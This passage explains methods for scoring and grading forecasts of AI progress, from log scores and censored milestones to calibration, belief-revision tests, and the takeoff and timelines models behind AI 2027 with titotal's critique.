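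With *e* as the log of the outcome divided by the median, the log score for one year is

log score = −ln σ − ½ ln(2π) − *e*²/(2σ²)

For A in the fourth year, *e* is ln(0.8/1.6) = −0.693, so the score is 0.916 − 0.919 − 0.480/0.32, or about −1.50. The table gives the size of each error and the resulting score.

| Year | Outcome | A's median | B's median | A's error | B's error | A's log score | B's log score |
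|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.15 | −0.06 | −0.71 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.13 | −1.50 | −0.71 |
| Total | | | | 1.30 | 0.39 | −2.26 | −2.82 |

B's medians were much closer overall, but A has the better log score because its forecasts were sharper. Sharpness is how narrow a forecast is, regardless of the outcome. A's curve is half as wide as B's and therefore twice as tall at its peak, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to A's score relative to B's each year, and 2.77 over four years. A's misses lower its score by 2.25, while B's lower its score by only 0.04, so A's total is 0.57 higher. This means the product of A's densities for the four outcomes is about 1.8 times B's.

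In the first year both medians are exactly right, and A wins only because its forecast is sharper. A wins the second year by almost as much. In the third year, B's median is far closer to the outcome and the two scores are nearly equal. B wins the fourth year by 0.79, because the outcome is only half of A's median and lies outside A's 80% interval. If the fifth-year outcome were 1.2, when A's doubling would have given 3.2, B would lead by about 1.7 in total.

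B lost by being far too unsure. B's typical error was about 0.11, a seventh of the stated sigma. With the same medians and a sigma of 0.4, B's total would have been −0.18, and any sigma from 0.4 to about 0.69 would have beaten A. A's errors matched the stated sigma in size, though they were all in the same direction and grew each year. With a sigma of 0.8, A's total would have fallen to −3.35, and with a sigma of 0.2, it would have fallen to −6.23. The log score typically penalizes overconfidence much more than underconfidence, as it does here.

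Other proper scores lead to different conclusions. All the figures below are totals on the log scale. Lower is better for every score except the log score.

| Score | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error of the median | 1.30 | 0.39 | B |
| Log score | −2.26 | −2.82 | A |
| CRPS | 0.98 | 0.77 | B |
| Interval score, 80% interval | 5.91 | 8.20 | A |
| Quantile loss at 10%, 50% and 90% | 1.24 | 1.02 | B |

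The CRPS rewards sharpness less, relative to its penalty for distance. When both medians are exactly right, the penalty is 0.09 for A and 0.19 for B, but in the fourth year it is 0.48 for A and 0.20 for B. On the raw scale, B's lead is even larger, at 0.35 to A's 0.81, and the fourth year makes up about two thirds of A's total.

Du notes that strictly proper scores can disagree in this way whenever neither forecaster is perfect. The direction of the disagreement can also vary. In Du's example, where one forecast is too wide and the other too narrow, the wide one does better on the log score and the narrow one does better on the CRPS. Anyone who picks the score after seeing the outcomes can therefore pick the winner. Du recommends always including the log score. For multipliers, adding the CRPS on the log scale is useful because readers can then see that B's medians were closer and that B's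 stated uncertainty was far too large. Whether four outcomes are enough to distinguish skill from luck is a separate question.

### Milestones not yet reached

A grader may want to score a forecast of an arrival date before the milestone arrives. Suppose AI has not automated all coding by the end of 2028. The invented arrival forecast gave this outcome a 56% chance, so its log score is ln 0.56, or −0.58. How the forecaster divided the 56% between later years and never doesn't affect the score, because that division can't be tested yet. If the milestone arrives before the cut-off date, the forecast gets its ordinary log score. For an arrival in 2028, to which the forecast gave 20%, that would be ln 0.20, or −1.61.

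This is the usual log score with all the later dates merged into one answer, so it remains proper, as *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) proves for medical data. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) extends the method to other scores by cutting the forecast off where the observations stop and then applying any proper score.

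A grader can also score each year separately without counting anything twice. The chance of no arrival in 2027 was 76%. Given that, the chance of no arrival in 2028 was 56/76, or about 74%. The two log scores are −0.27 and −0.31, which add up to the same −0.58.

Scoring only the milestones that AI has reached would favour whoever named the earliest dates. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) demonstrate this bias in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, using simulated failure dates for 10,000 products. One forecaster used all the available information correctly, and another had the same information but systematically predicted failure too early. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, the forecaster who predicted too early had the better average CRPS, 0.24 against 0.32 (lower is better). When Taggart and colleagues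 counted every product and cut the CRPS off at six months, the forecaster who used the information correctly scored better, 0.23 against 0.28.

Medians and intervals can also be scored before a milestone arrives. The grader replaces every forecast or outcome date after the cut-off with the cut-off date, then applies quantile loss. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, medians of 2032 and 2060 both have zero loss, and only a later cut-off can distinguish them. No such method exists for means, because two forecasts can be identical up to the cut-off and still have different means. Rankings can also change with the cut-off. In the simulation, a well-informed forecaster who predicted failure too late beat a less informed but unbiased one with a six-month cut-off and lost with a twelve-month one.

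### Skill against a baseline

A score on its own doesn't show whether the questions were hard. Skill is how much better a forecaster does than a simple rule that anyone could have applied. For yes-or-no questions, the simplest rule is to answer 50% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, reported a score of 0.22 for his AI forecasts in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) and called it "slightly better than chance". Levermore (2023) compared the median answers in a 2016 survey of AI experts, which scored 0.21, with altered copies of the same answers. The copies scored 0.26 when everything was expected to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 when everything was expected sooner by the same factor.

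For yearly rates, the natural baseline is that last year's trend continues. Suppose the excess had been growing by half each year before A and B made their forecasts. The baseline's medians are then 0.2, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.675. With a sigma of 0.4, its log score over the four years is −0.21. A beat B, but the baseline scored far better than both.

That result depends on the baseline's width. With a sigma of 0.8, the baseline scores −2.83 and comes last, just behind B. The grader should therefore base the width on the same rule's errors in earlier years. The baseline must also use only information that was available when the forecasters made their forecasts. If the grader resets the baseline's starting point every January, the grader should compare it with forecasts that are also updated every January.

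The grader must also decide which trend to continue. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to the history of four measures of AI capability and compares how well each curve predicts data it was not fitted to. It finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, and for those three a straight line through the whole history would be too easy to beat.

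Weather forecasters often express skill as a fraction:

skill = (forecaster's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score)

A skill score of 0 matches the baseline, and 1 is perfect. But Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The denominator depends on the outcomes, so a forecaster can gain by shading the forecast towards outcomes that make the denominator small. For the Brier score, this gain shrinks as independent forecasts accumulate, and Bosse and colleagues describe using skill scores as largely unproblematic. Yearly AI forecasts have few outcomes, so it is safer to report the difference between the forecaster's score and the baseline's. Subtracting the baseline's score can't change the forecaster's best answer, because the forecast doesn't affect that score.

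### Forecasts published as a point or a story

If a forecaster publishes only one number per year and calls it a median, the grader can use the absolute error on the log scale. This error is comparable with the CRPS of a full distribution, because the CRPS of a single point is its absolute error, but the comparison can be odd. Grading only the medians, without the distributions, would improve B's score from 0.77 to 0.39 and worsen A's from 0.98 to 1.30.

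A grader can't apply the log score to a bare point forecast, which gives every other value a probability of zero. The grader could supply the missing width, for instance by giving everyone the same sigma, based on past errors. But the ranking would then depend only on the squared errors of the medians. B would beat A whatever the sigma, scoring −0.18 to A's −2.26 with a sigma of 0.4, and −2.82 to A's −3.35 with a sigma of 0.8. The order of A and B in the original example came from their different widths, which a point forecast leaves out.

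A forecast written as a story takes more work to score, because the grader has to break it into dated claims and assign a probability to each. Brundage's early forecasts had no stated probabilities, and he suggested that other people might assign them to reduce bias. Even so, someone who already knows what happened may find it hard to judge how confident the forecaster sounded. The wording of a claim can also make it hard to grade. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses its author's prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The author decided in the middle of the year that the prediction had failed, then found the case more ambiguous than expected.

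Even a careful grader can't tell how the author thought the events in a story depended on each other. If one early delay pushes back every later event, a grader who counts claims separately will record many errors where the author made one. The author may also have expected only a small share of the details to be correct. Publishing probabilities for the main claims alongside the story would avoid most of these problems.

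## Few outcomes, linked outcomes and calibration

Suppose a forecaster publishes an 80% interval for each of five years, and all five outcomes fall inside. If the years are independent, the chance of this is 0.8^5, or 33%, when the intervals are perfectly calibrated, and 0.6^5, or 8%, when they contain the outcome only 60% of the time. The record is therefore about 4.2 times as likely in the first case. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should now give the first an 81% chance.

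A timid forecaster, whose intervals are wide enough to contain the outcome 95% of the time, is even more likely to produce this record, with a 77% chance of five hits in five years. A few misses are also weak evidence, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 26% chance of missing at least two years out of five.

With 35 independent intervals, a grader could reject a forecaster's claim that the intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time if 12 or more miss. This rule would wrongly reject a calibrated forecaster about 3% of the time. If the intervals actually contained the outcome only 60% of the time, the rule would catch this in about four cases out of five. A forecaster who gives one interval a year would need 35 years to produce enough of them for this test.

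### Linked years

Successive years of AI progress are not independent. A forecaster who overestimates how much AI helps researchers will probably be too high in every year. If the errors in any two years have correlation ρ (0 means unrelated, 1 means they move in lockstep), then *n* years carry as much information as this many independent ones:

effective number of observations = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

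The formula gives the number of independent errors whose average would have the same variance as the average of *n* equally correlated errors. Five years with a correlation ρ of 0.8 count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent observations. More years hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 1.25.

The clean record loses most of its value as evidence of calibration if hits are strongly correlated. In a standard model of correlated yes-or-no outcomes (the beta-binomial), with a correlation of 0.8 between hits, the calibrated forecaster has a 73% chance of five hits and the forecaster with 60% coverage has a 50% chance. Five hits are therefore only about 1.5 times as likely from the calibrated forecaster as from the other, compared with 1.3 times for a single hit.

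The figure of 0.8 is an assumption, but a simple calculation gives a similar value. Suppose that each year brings an independent, lasting change in the growth rate that the forecaster didn't expect, and that the forecaster made all five forecasts at the start. Each year's error then includes the surprises from earlier years, so the average correlation between two years' errors is 0.69 and the five years count as 1.3 observations. A grader can remove this part of the correlation by scoring only the forecast made each January for the coming year, but the errors will still be correlated if the forecaster keeps a mistaken belief from one January to the next.

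Mistakes also compound faster when they persist from year to year. If the typical surprise is 0.2 a year on the natural log scale, the typical error after five years is a factor of about 1.6 when the surprises are independent, and about 2.7 when the same surprise recurs every year.

### A process that may change speed

Forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often something happens. They have not agreed on one for AI progress. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread, while scores on recent AI benchmarks have risen much faster, and neither set of cases includes a technology that did a large part of the research on its own successor.

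*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares AGI forecasting to early climate projection and pandemic modelling. In both, the events that matter are too rare to give forecasters regular feedback. The review contains no new forecasting data, and language models drafted most of its text under human direction. It cites an analysis of 95 old predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier failed predictions.

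A forecaster's good record in slow years may be no evidence of how well they will forecast fast ones. Suppose two forecasters both expect the multiplier to be 1.2, 1.3 and 1.45 in the next three years. After that, one expects the amount above 1 to keep growing by half each year. The other expects it to triple each year, because they think AI will by then be choosing experiments as well as coding them. Their scores for the first three years will be identical, but for the sixth year the first expects a multiplier of about 2.5 and the second about 13.

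The early years are more informative if acceleration comes gradually. Sarma and colleagues cite the researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 argument that AI will speed up AI research slightly before it does so modestly, and modestly before dramatically. On this view, a forecaster who expects a feedback loop should also expect the yearly growth rate to start rising early, which a grader can check. A forecaster who expects a sudden change at a threshold can accept the same early data without changing the forecast, unless the forecast says when AI will cross the threshold.

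Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies adopted it as a shared target. An optimistic AI forecast can attract money and talent, while an alarming one may prompt regulation. When a forecast comes true, a grader can't tell how much was due to foresight and how much to the forecast's influence.

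### More questions with nearer dates

Nobody can grade forecasts of AGI until it arrives, so Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. These give graders far more outcomes than one forecast a year. But forty questions that resolve in the same year, with an average correlation of 0.3, are worth only about three independent observations. If the organisers choose questions whose outcomes have different causes, such as questions on chip supply, mathematics and company revenue, and the correlation falls to 0.05, the forty are worth almost fourteen independent observations.

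Questions with nearer dates would also make some existing predictions easier to judge. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research gave the company some credit for predicting anything, but wished it had been more precise and had predicted intermediate steps. Without those steps, the prediction can be judged on only one outcome. Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%, and if powerful AI didn't arrive by then, that would do little to show whether 6% was a better estimate than, say, 20%.

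It takes time to learn anything from forecasting tournaments. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the shortest timelines are right, most of the research they propose will come too late.

### Wider intervals and mixtures of models

A forecaster's model can be wrong in ways its output does not reflect, so the forecaster can widen or shift the forecast to allow for this. Lifland did so in April 2025, when he set his median date for the superhuman coder two to three years after the median from the group's model. He has since said that his own date, 2030, looks closer to right.

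It is hard to judge how much to widen an interval. If it is too wide, every outcome counts as a hit, and proper scores penalize the excess width. Past model errors are one guide. In July 2025, corrections to the group's old model helped to make Lifland's median date for AGI two years later, and by November early results from the replacement model had added two more years. An interval that covers only the uncertainty about one model's inputs leaves out errors of this size.

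Combining several models also widens the forecast if the forecaster averages their probabilities. Suppose one model gives a median excess of 1 and another gives 4, both with a sigma of 0.4 on the log scale. Their 80% intervals are 0.6 to 1.7 and 2.4 to 6.7. Weighting the models equally gives a combined 80% interval of 0.7 to 5.6. If the forecaster instead averages the medians on the log scale, which gives 2, and keeps the same sigma, the interval is only 1.2 to 3.3. Under either model, the outcome has only about a one in three chance of falling in that range, so the forecaster would be far too confident.

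Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share assumptions. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's group was using three methods to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, extrapolating from coding uplift, company revenue and the length of task that AI can complete. All three gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the main inputs to all three, and the same model turned them into dates. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though it accepted that unconscious bias was possible. If the errors of the three methods have a correlation of 0.7, together they provide only as much evidence as 1.25 independent methods.

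### Weighting forecasters by short-range accuracy

Graders could also give more weight to forecasters who have done well on short-range questions. The best evidence comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. According to Sarma and colleagues, the organisers could identify people and methods that substantially outperformed simple baselines, and weighting forecasters by their records can substantially improve a combined forecast.

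The tournament shows that skill lasts from one question to the next when the questions are alike. It doesn't show that people who are accurate over months are also accurate over decades, or on a process that changes speed. Sarma and colleagues treat whether skill extends to long-range forecasts as an open problem, and warn that someone may be well calibrated on precise short-term questions but poorly calibrated on vague long-term ones. Skill also may not carry over between subjects. Sarma and colleagues report that in one series of forecasts about AI benchmarks, superforecasters underestimated progress by more than the machine-learning specialist who ran the series.

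A sensible adjustment is therefore small. Someone who first gave the two forecasters equal weight would, after five linked hits, give 59% to the one more likely to be calibrated. If this skill has only an even chance of carrying over to long-range questions, that weight falls to about 55%.

### What revisions show before any outcome

A grader can learn about a forecaster before any question resolves by watching how the forecaster's probabilities change. Someone who expects to say 40% next month should say 40% now, because they already know the reason for the expected change. Today's probability for a fixed event should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might give later, weighted by how likely each one is. Statisticians call a series with this property a martingale.

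*Martingale Score* (2025) turns this into a simple test for language models, which would work equally well for human forecasters. The test regresses each change in belief on the belief before it:

change = β₁ × previous belief + β₀ + error

If the forecaster updates rationally, the slope β₁ is zero. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise further and low beliefs tend to fall further, so the forecaster is becoming entrenched. A negative slope suggests over-reaction.

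Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive another test. They define the movement of a series of probabilities π as the sum of its squared changes, and uncertainty as π(1 − π), which is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a rational forecaster, the two are linked:

expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

In the proof, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty for a change from π to π′ simplifies to (2π − 1)(π − π′). The forecaster already knows the first factor, and the second averages zero for a martingale, so the product averages zero. A forecaster who keeps making large changes to a probability without becoming more certain is probably reacting to noise.

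The invented arrival forecast illustrates the result. It gave a 44% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, including 24% for 2027. If automation arrives in 2027, the 44% becomes 100%. If it doesn't, the forecaster should lower it to 20/76, or 26%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two forecasts still average 44%, and expected movement and expected reduction in uncertainty are both 0.099.

The most likely change here is a fall, which has a 76% chance. A long run of small changes in one direction can therefore be rational if it balances a small chance of a large jump the other way. Augenblick and Rabin make the same point with a politician who loses an election if he commits a single gaffe. Each day without a gaffe slightly raises his chance of winning.

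A median date can drift even on average. The invented forecast has a median of 2029. If 2027 passes without automation and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median moves to 2030. If 2028 passes the same way, it moves to the end of 2031.

### How much data the tests need

These tests need many revisions. For a single question that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecaster has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69. A forecaster moving between 20% and 80% would need eight swings to exceed that. There is no corresponding lower limit for a single question. For pooled questions, they suggest a total movement of at least 3, which takes about 12 questions that start at 50% and all resolve. A five-point revision adds only 0.0025, so reaching 3 on unresolved questions would take 1,200 such revisions.

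Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement in the forecasts than reduction in uncertainty. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event also tended to do so on others, so the tendency looks like a lasting personal trait.

Noise in published probabilities can make a rational forecaster fail the movement test. If each probability carries a random error with variance σ², the expected excess movement is 2σ² per revision. With errors of five percentage points, that is 0.005, twice the movement of a real five-point revision. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that both the slope test and the movement test can make a rational agent look over-reactive. Noise is harder to accept as an explanation for the 20% excess movement among geopolitical forecasters. Augenblick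 and Rabin calculate that noise would have to scatter reported beliefs across a range almost 50 points wide to produce that excess.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) finds that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. An AI forecaster with this habit would revise a forecast too much after an ordinary model release and too little after a result that settled a question. The two errors could partly cancel in a test that pools all revisions.

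### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's revisions

The table below extends the earlier comparison of AGI medians with more entries from the AI Futures Project's list, which runs to January 2026. In April the group moved both about a year and a half earlier, which gives the approximate dates in the last row. A dash means the list has no entry.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
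| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 | – | 2032 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | – |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Some of the changes have clear causes. In December 2024 Lifland moved his median earlier because early versions of the group's model gave shorter timelines than he had expected and AI had done better than he expected on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering. In July 2025 he moved it later in response to corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In mid-2024 he had moved it earlier by three years. He doesn't fully remember why, but thinks it was partly because he was spending time with people who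 had shorter timelines.

The April 2026 revision reflected both new data and new assumptions. According to the AI Futures Project, both forecasters now thought that the length of task AI can complete was doubling faster, partly because METR had revised its measurements. Kokotajlo changed his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland changed his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought that an Automated Coder would need to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person three years. He reduced this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

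Both men have changed their forecasts in both directions, and Sarma and colleagues call the shift to later dates in 2025 a healthy sign that forecasters were responding to evidence. But we can't tell from the series whether either man updates rationally. Kokotajlo's median moved later four times in a row before it moved earlier. If each direction were equally likely, four moves in one direction would happen one time in eight. Some of his shift to later dates would have happened even if he hadn't changed his mind, because 2025 ended without AGI. To calculate how much, a grader would need the probability he had given to AGI arriving in 2025, which the list of medians doesn't include.

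Even if the list gave averages, a reader would need to know how uncertain the forecaster was at the time to judge the size of the changes. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, is very likely under some rational process. The list does contain a few probabilities for fixed dates, all from before 2024. Kokotajlo raised his chance of human-level AI by 2040 from 30% in 2018 to 40% in early 2020. Lifland raised his chance of transformative AI by 2036 from a little over 10% in 2021 to about 20% in July 2022. The total movement is about 0.02, compared with the suggested minimum of 3.

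The two series are also not independent, because both men use the same model and data and influence each other. Kokotajlo's change in February 2025 came mainly from an argument Lifland had helped develop. Their medians were eleven years apart in January 2024 and three years apart in April 2025. They may have converged because the evidence improved, or because the two colleagues talked to each other.

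Earlier entries show a much larger trend. Kokotajlo's median fell from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Sarma and colleagues find a similar shift across surveys, prediction markets and models, and rate its direction as one of the more robust signals. The shift is good evidence that forecasters have come to expect AI sooner, but it isn't a reason to expect the next revision to be earlier too, because a forecaster who had such a reason should already have revised their forecast.

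### Who gets noticed and what gets graded

A clean record means even less if the forecaster became known because of it. Suppose 220 people publish five yearly intervals each, and 20 of them are calibrated while the other 200 have intervals that contain the outcome only 60% of the time. If the years are independent and each person's luck is separate, about seven calibrated forecasters and sixteen overconfident ones will have perfect records. A journalist who interviews one of them at random has about a 70% chance of choosing an overconfident forecaster. Before giving anyone credit, a grader needs to know how many others made similar forecasts.

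Forecasters are also selected by belief, because people who expect advanced AI soon are more likely to study it and publish forecasts about it. In 2021 Lifland allowed for this by discounting the short timelines of people in AI and AI safety. This is a reasonable correction for who takes part, but it doesn't show whether those people are wrong. Lifland's own median later moved about three decades towards theirs.

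Choosing which predictions to grade can bias the result as much as choosing which forecasters to grade. Someone with no skill who makes 20 even-odds claims will get at least five right more than 99% of the time, so an admirer can almost always find five successes to quote, and a critic can find five failures just as easily. *AI 2027* gives graders especially wide choice because its story contains many details that its authors thought unlikely. A grader who counts those details will give it a worse grade than one who counts only the main claims.

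Authors who grade themselves face the same choices. When Kokotajlo's group compared *AI 2027* with events again in 2026, it removed some predictions whose dates had passed and left out one about Chinese computing power because it had too little data. Each decision may be reasonable, but the group made them after seeing the outcomes. A forecaster can publish every question with its probability and resolution rule before the first one resolves. The grader can then score all of them, which rules out this kind of selection.

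## Models that turn assumptions into yearly forecasts

Some forecasters publish the model behind their dates, so readers can change an assumption and see how far the forecast moves. Models of AI progress all need roughly the same inputs: how capable AI is now, how fast it is improving, how capable it must become to reach the milestone being forecast, and how much it will speed up its own development. Forecasters can measure some of these inputs but guess most of them.

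### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

In the takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a company has a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the scenario, and estimate when AI would reach three further milestones. A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human researcher 30 times faster, and the company can run 30 copies of it for each of its human researchers. A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and median researchers at a leading company. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best humans at every cognitive task.

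Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how many years humans would need to get from each milestone to the next without help from AI or more training compute. They also guessed the progress multiplier at each milestone.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone (80% interval) | Median date | 80% interval for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) | – |
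| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

The multiplier rises exponentially as the work between two milestones gets done. Halfway from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, for example, it is √(5 × 25), or about 11. Each small piece of work takes its human-only time divided by the multiplier at that point. If the whole gap takes humans *H* years and the multiplier goes from *a* to *b*, adding up the pieces gives

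calendar time = *H* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

With *H* = 4, *a* = 5 and *b* = 25, this is 0.40 years, or just under five months. The next gap takes 0.30 years and the last one takes 0.16. At these settings, AI does 118 years' worth of human-only research in about ten months, including 95 years' worth in the last two months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland got the published dates from a Monte Carlo simulation that drew the human-only times at random. The simulated medians for the three gaps add up to about nine months, but the median for the whole period is 13 months, because one very slow gap is enough to delay superintelligence.

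### Where the takeoff numbers come from

The estimate of 19 human-only years is a calculation with two guesses in it. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that ten years' worth of research would produce an AI equal to the median researcher at a leading company, and that five more would produce the superhuman AI researcher. Those five years multiply the total research done by 1.5. The next gap is twice as large, so they assumed that it requires multiplying the total by 1.5 twice:

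15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

If the earlier step takes ten years instead of five, the same formula gives 20 × 2² − 20 = 60 years. It gives 2.3 years if that step takes one year and almost 400 if it takes 25, a range that covers nearly the entire 80% interval in the table. The wide range for this gap therefore comes mostly from uncertainty about a single guess, which the formula magnifies.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier in three ways. First, they listed the ways such an AI would save compute and choose better experiments, as they had for the superhuman coder. This gave 417, which they thought was too high. Second, they started with researchers working 30 times faster. Informal polls suggested that cutting compute by a factor of 30 would slow research to about 22% of its usual speed, so the net gain was about sevenfold (30 × 0.22). Adjusting for more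 copies, higher skill and less diversity raised this to 26. Third, they used interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, whose typical answer was a fivefold speed-up of all AI progress. They doubled this to get software progress alone and multiplied by 2.5 because every copy would match the best researcher, which gave 24 after rounding and simulation.

Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 25. Both methods include the same factor of 2.5, so the agreement between 24 and 26 is weaker evidence than it seems. That factor came from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The same survey suggested that a company whose researchers all had the best judgement about experiments would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose researchers all had median judgement. They squared 3.25 to get about 10, then multiplied it by 25 to get 250 for the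 superintelligent AI researcher. For superintelligence, they multiplied by another 8, which they called a rough estimate.

The simulation used fixed multipliers, so the 80% intervals don't include uncertainty about them. It also left out growth in compute, which would make the later milestones arrive sooner. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch expected slower progress. Their median time from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher was one year, compared with 0.3 years in the simulation.

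### Extrapolating the time horizon

Forecasting when the superhuman coder would arrive needed a separate model. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, built a simple version by extending METR's measurements of the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. In March 2025 the best model could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months.

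If the doubling time stays the same, *n* doublings take 4.5 × *n* months. Lifland and Jurkovic also considered faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In that case, *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months

Forecasters disagreed widely about the time horizon at which AI would count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of working time, and Lifland's was 10 years. The table shows how long AI would take to reach each horizon from March 2025, ignoring any speed-up from AI's help with research.

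| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 working years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The disagreement about the required horizon moves the date by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by only eight months if it shortens. The shape of the curve also changes Lifland's date by three years, so someone who is unsure about both the horizon and the curve can't learn much from the extrapolation alone.

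Lifland's figure is so high because METR's tasks have clearer instructions than real work and are scored automatically, and because the people METR timed were usually not the best in the field. He thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real projects, measured against the best human engineers. To meet that standard, an AI might need a horizon of 10 years on METR's scale. Some people doubt that any finite horizon on that scale would be enough.

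Lifland gave faster-than-exponential growth a probability of 45%, and Jurkovic gave it 40%. Their main argument is that long tasks mostly require the same skills as shorter ones. Someone who can work independently for a week has already learned to plan and to recover from mistakes, so the step from a week to a year may be easier than the step from an hour to a week. Recent doublings were also faster than the long-run average, although there were few data points. However, AI has far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from than of hour-long ones. The recent acceleration could also be a single burst, caused by a new style of training whose easy gains will run out.

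The choice still mattered in the later *AI Futures Model*. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that switching to a plain exponential moved his model's date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, in line with recent data, the date was 2030.

### Adding up the gaps

Lifland preferred a more complicated version of the timelines model, which he and Jurkovic called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts with the predicted date when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, the research-engineering test. It then adds the time needed to overcome each obstacle between that AI and a superhuman coder, measured in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

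| Remaining obstacle | Lifland's median | FutureSearch's median |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made tests or feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| Specialized company work | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

Lifland's medians add up to 42.5 months and FutureSearch's to almost 75. The model then shortens these times to allow for AI's growing help with research. In April 2025 its median date was 2028 with Lifland's inputs, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. All three forecasts used the same structure, so the five-year range comes entirely from different guesses. FutureSearch's forecasters expected shorter delays than Lifland from task length, the obstacle with the most data, but much longer delays from missing feedback and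 unforeseen problems, which nobody had measured well.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed critique of both timelines models, including their code. Much of it concerned the curve in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. At the median settings, any number of doublings takes at most 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028 whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a millionth of a second. A Reddit user had already started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds and found that the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, with a median of 2035. Lifland answered that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also lower the probability that doublings have begun to shorten, because the argument for shortening applies mainly to long tasks.

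titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022 because of AI's help, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of that help was 3–30%. Even the curve labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially once the model added this help, and the curves at median settings fitted METR's historical data poorly.

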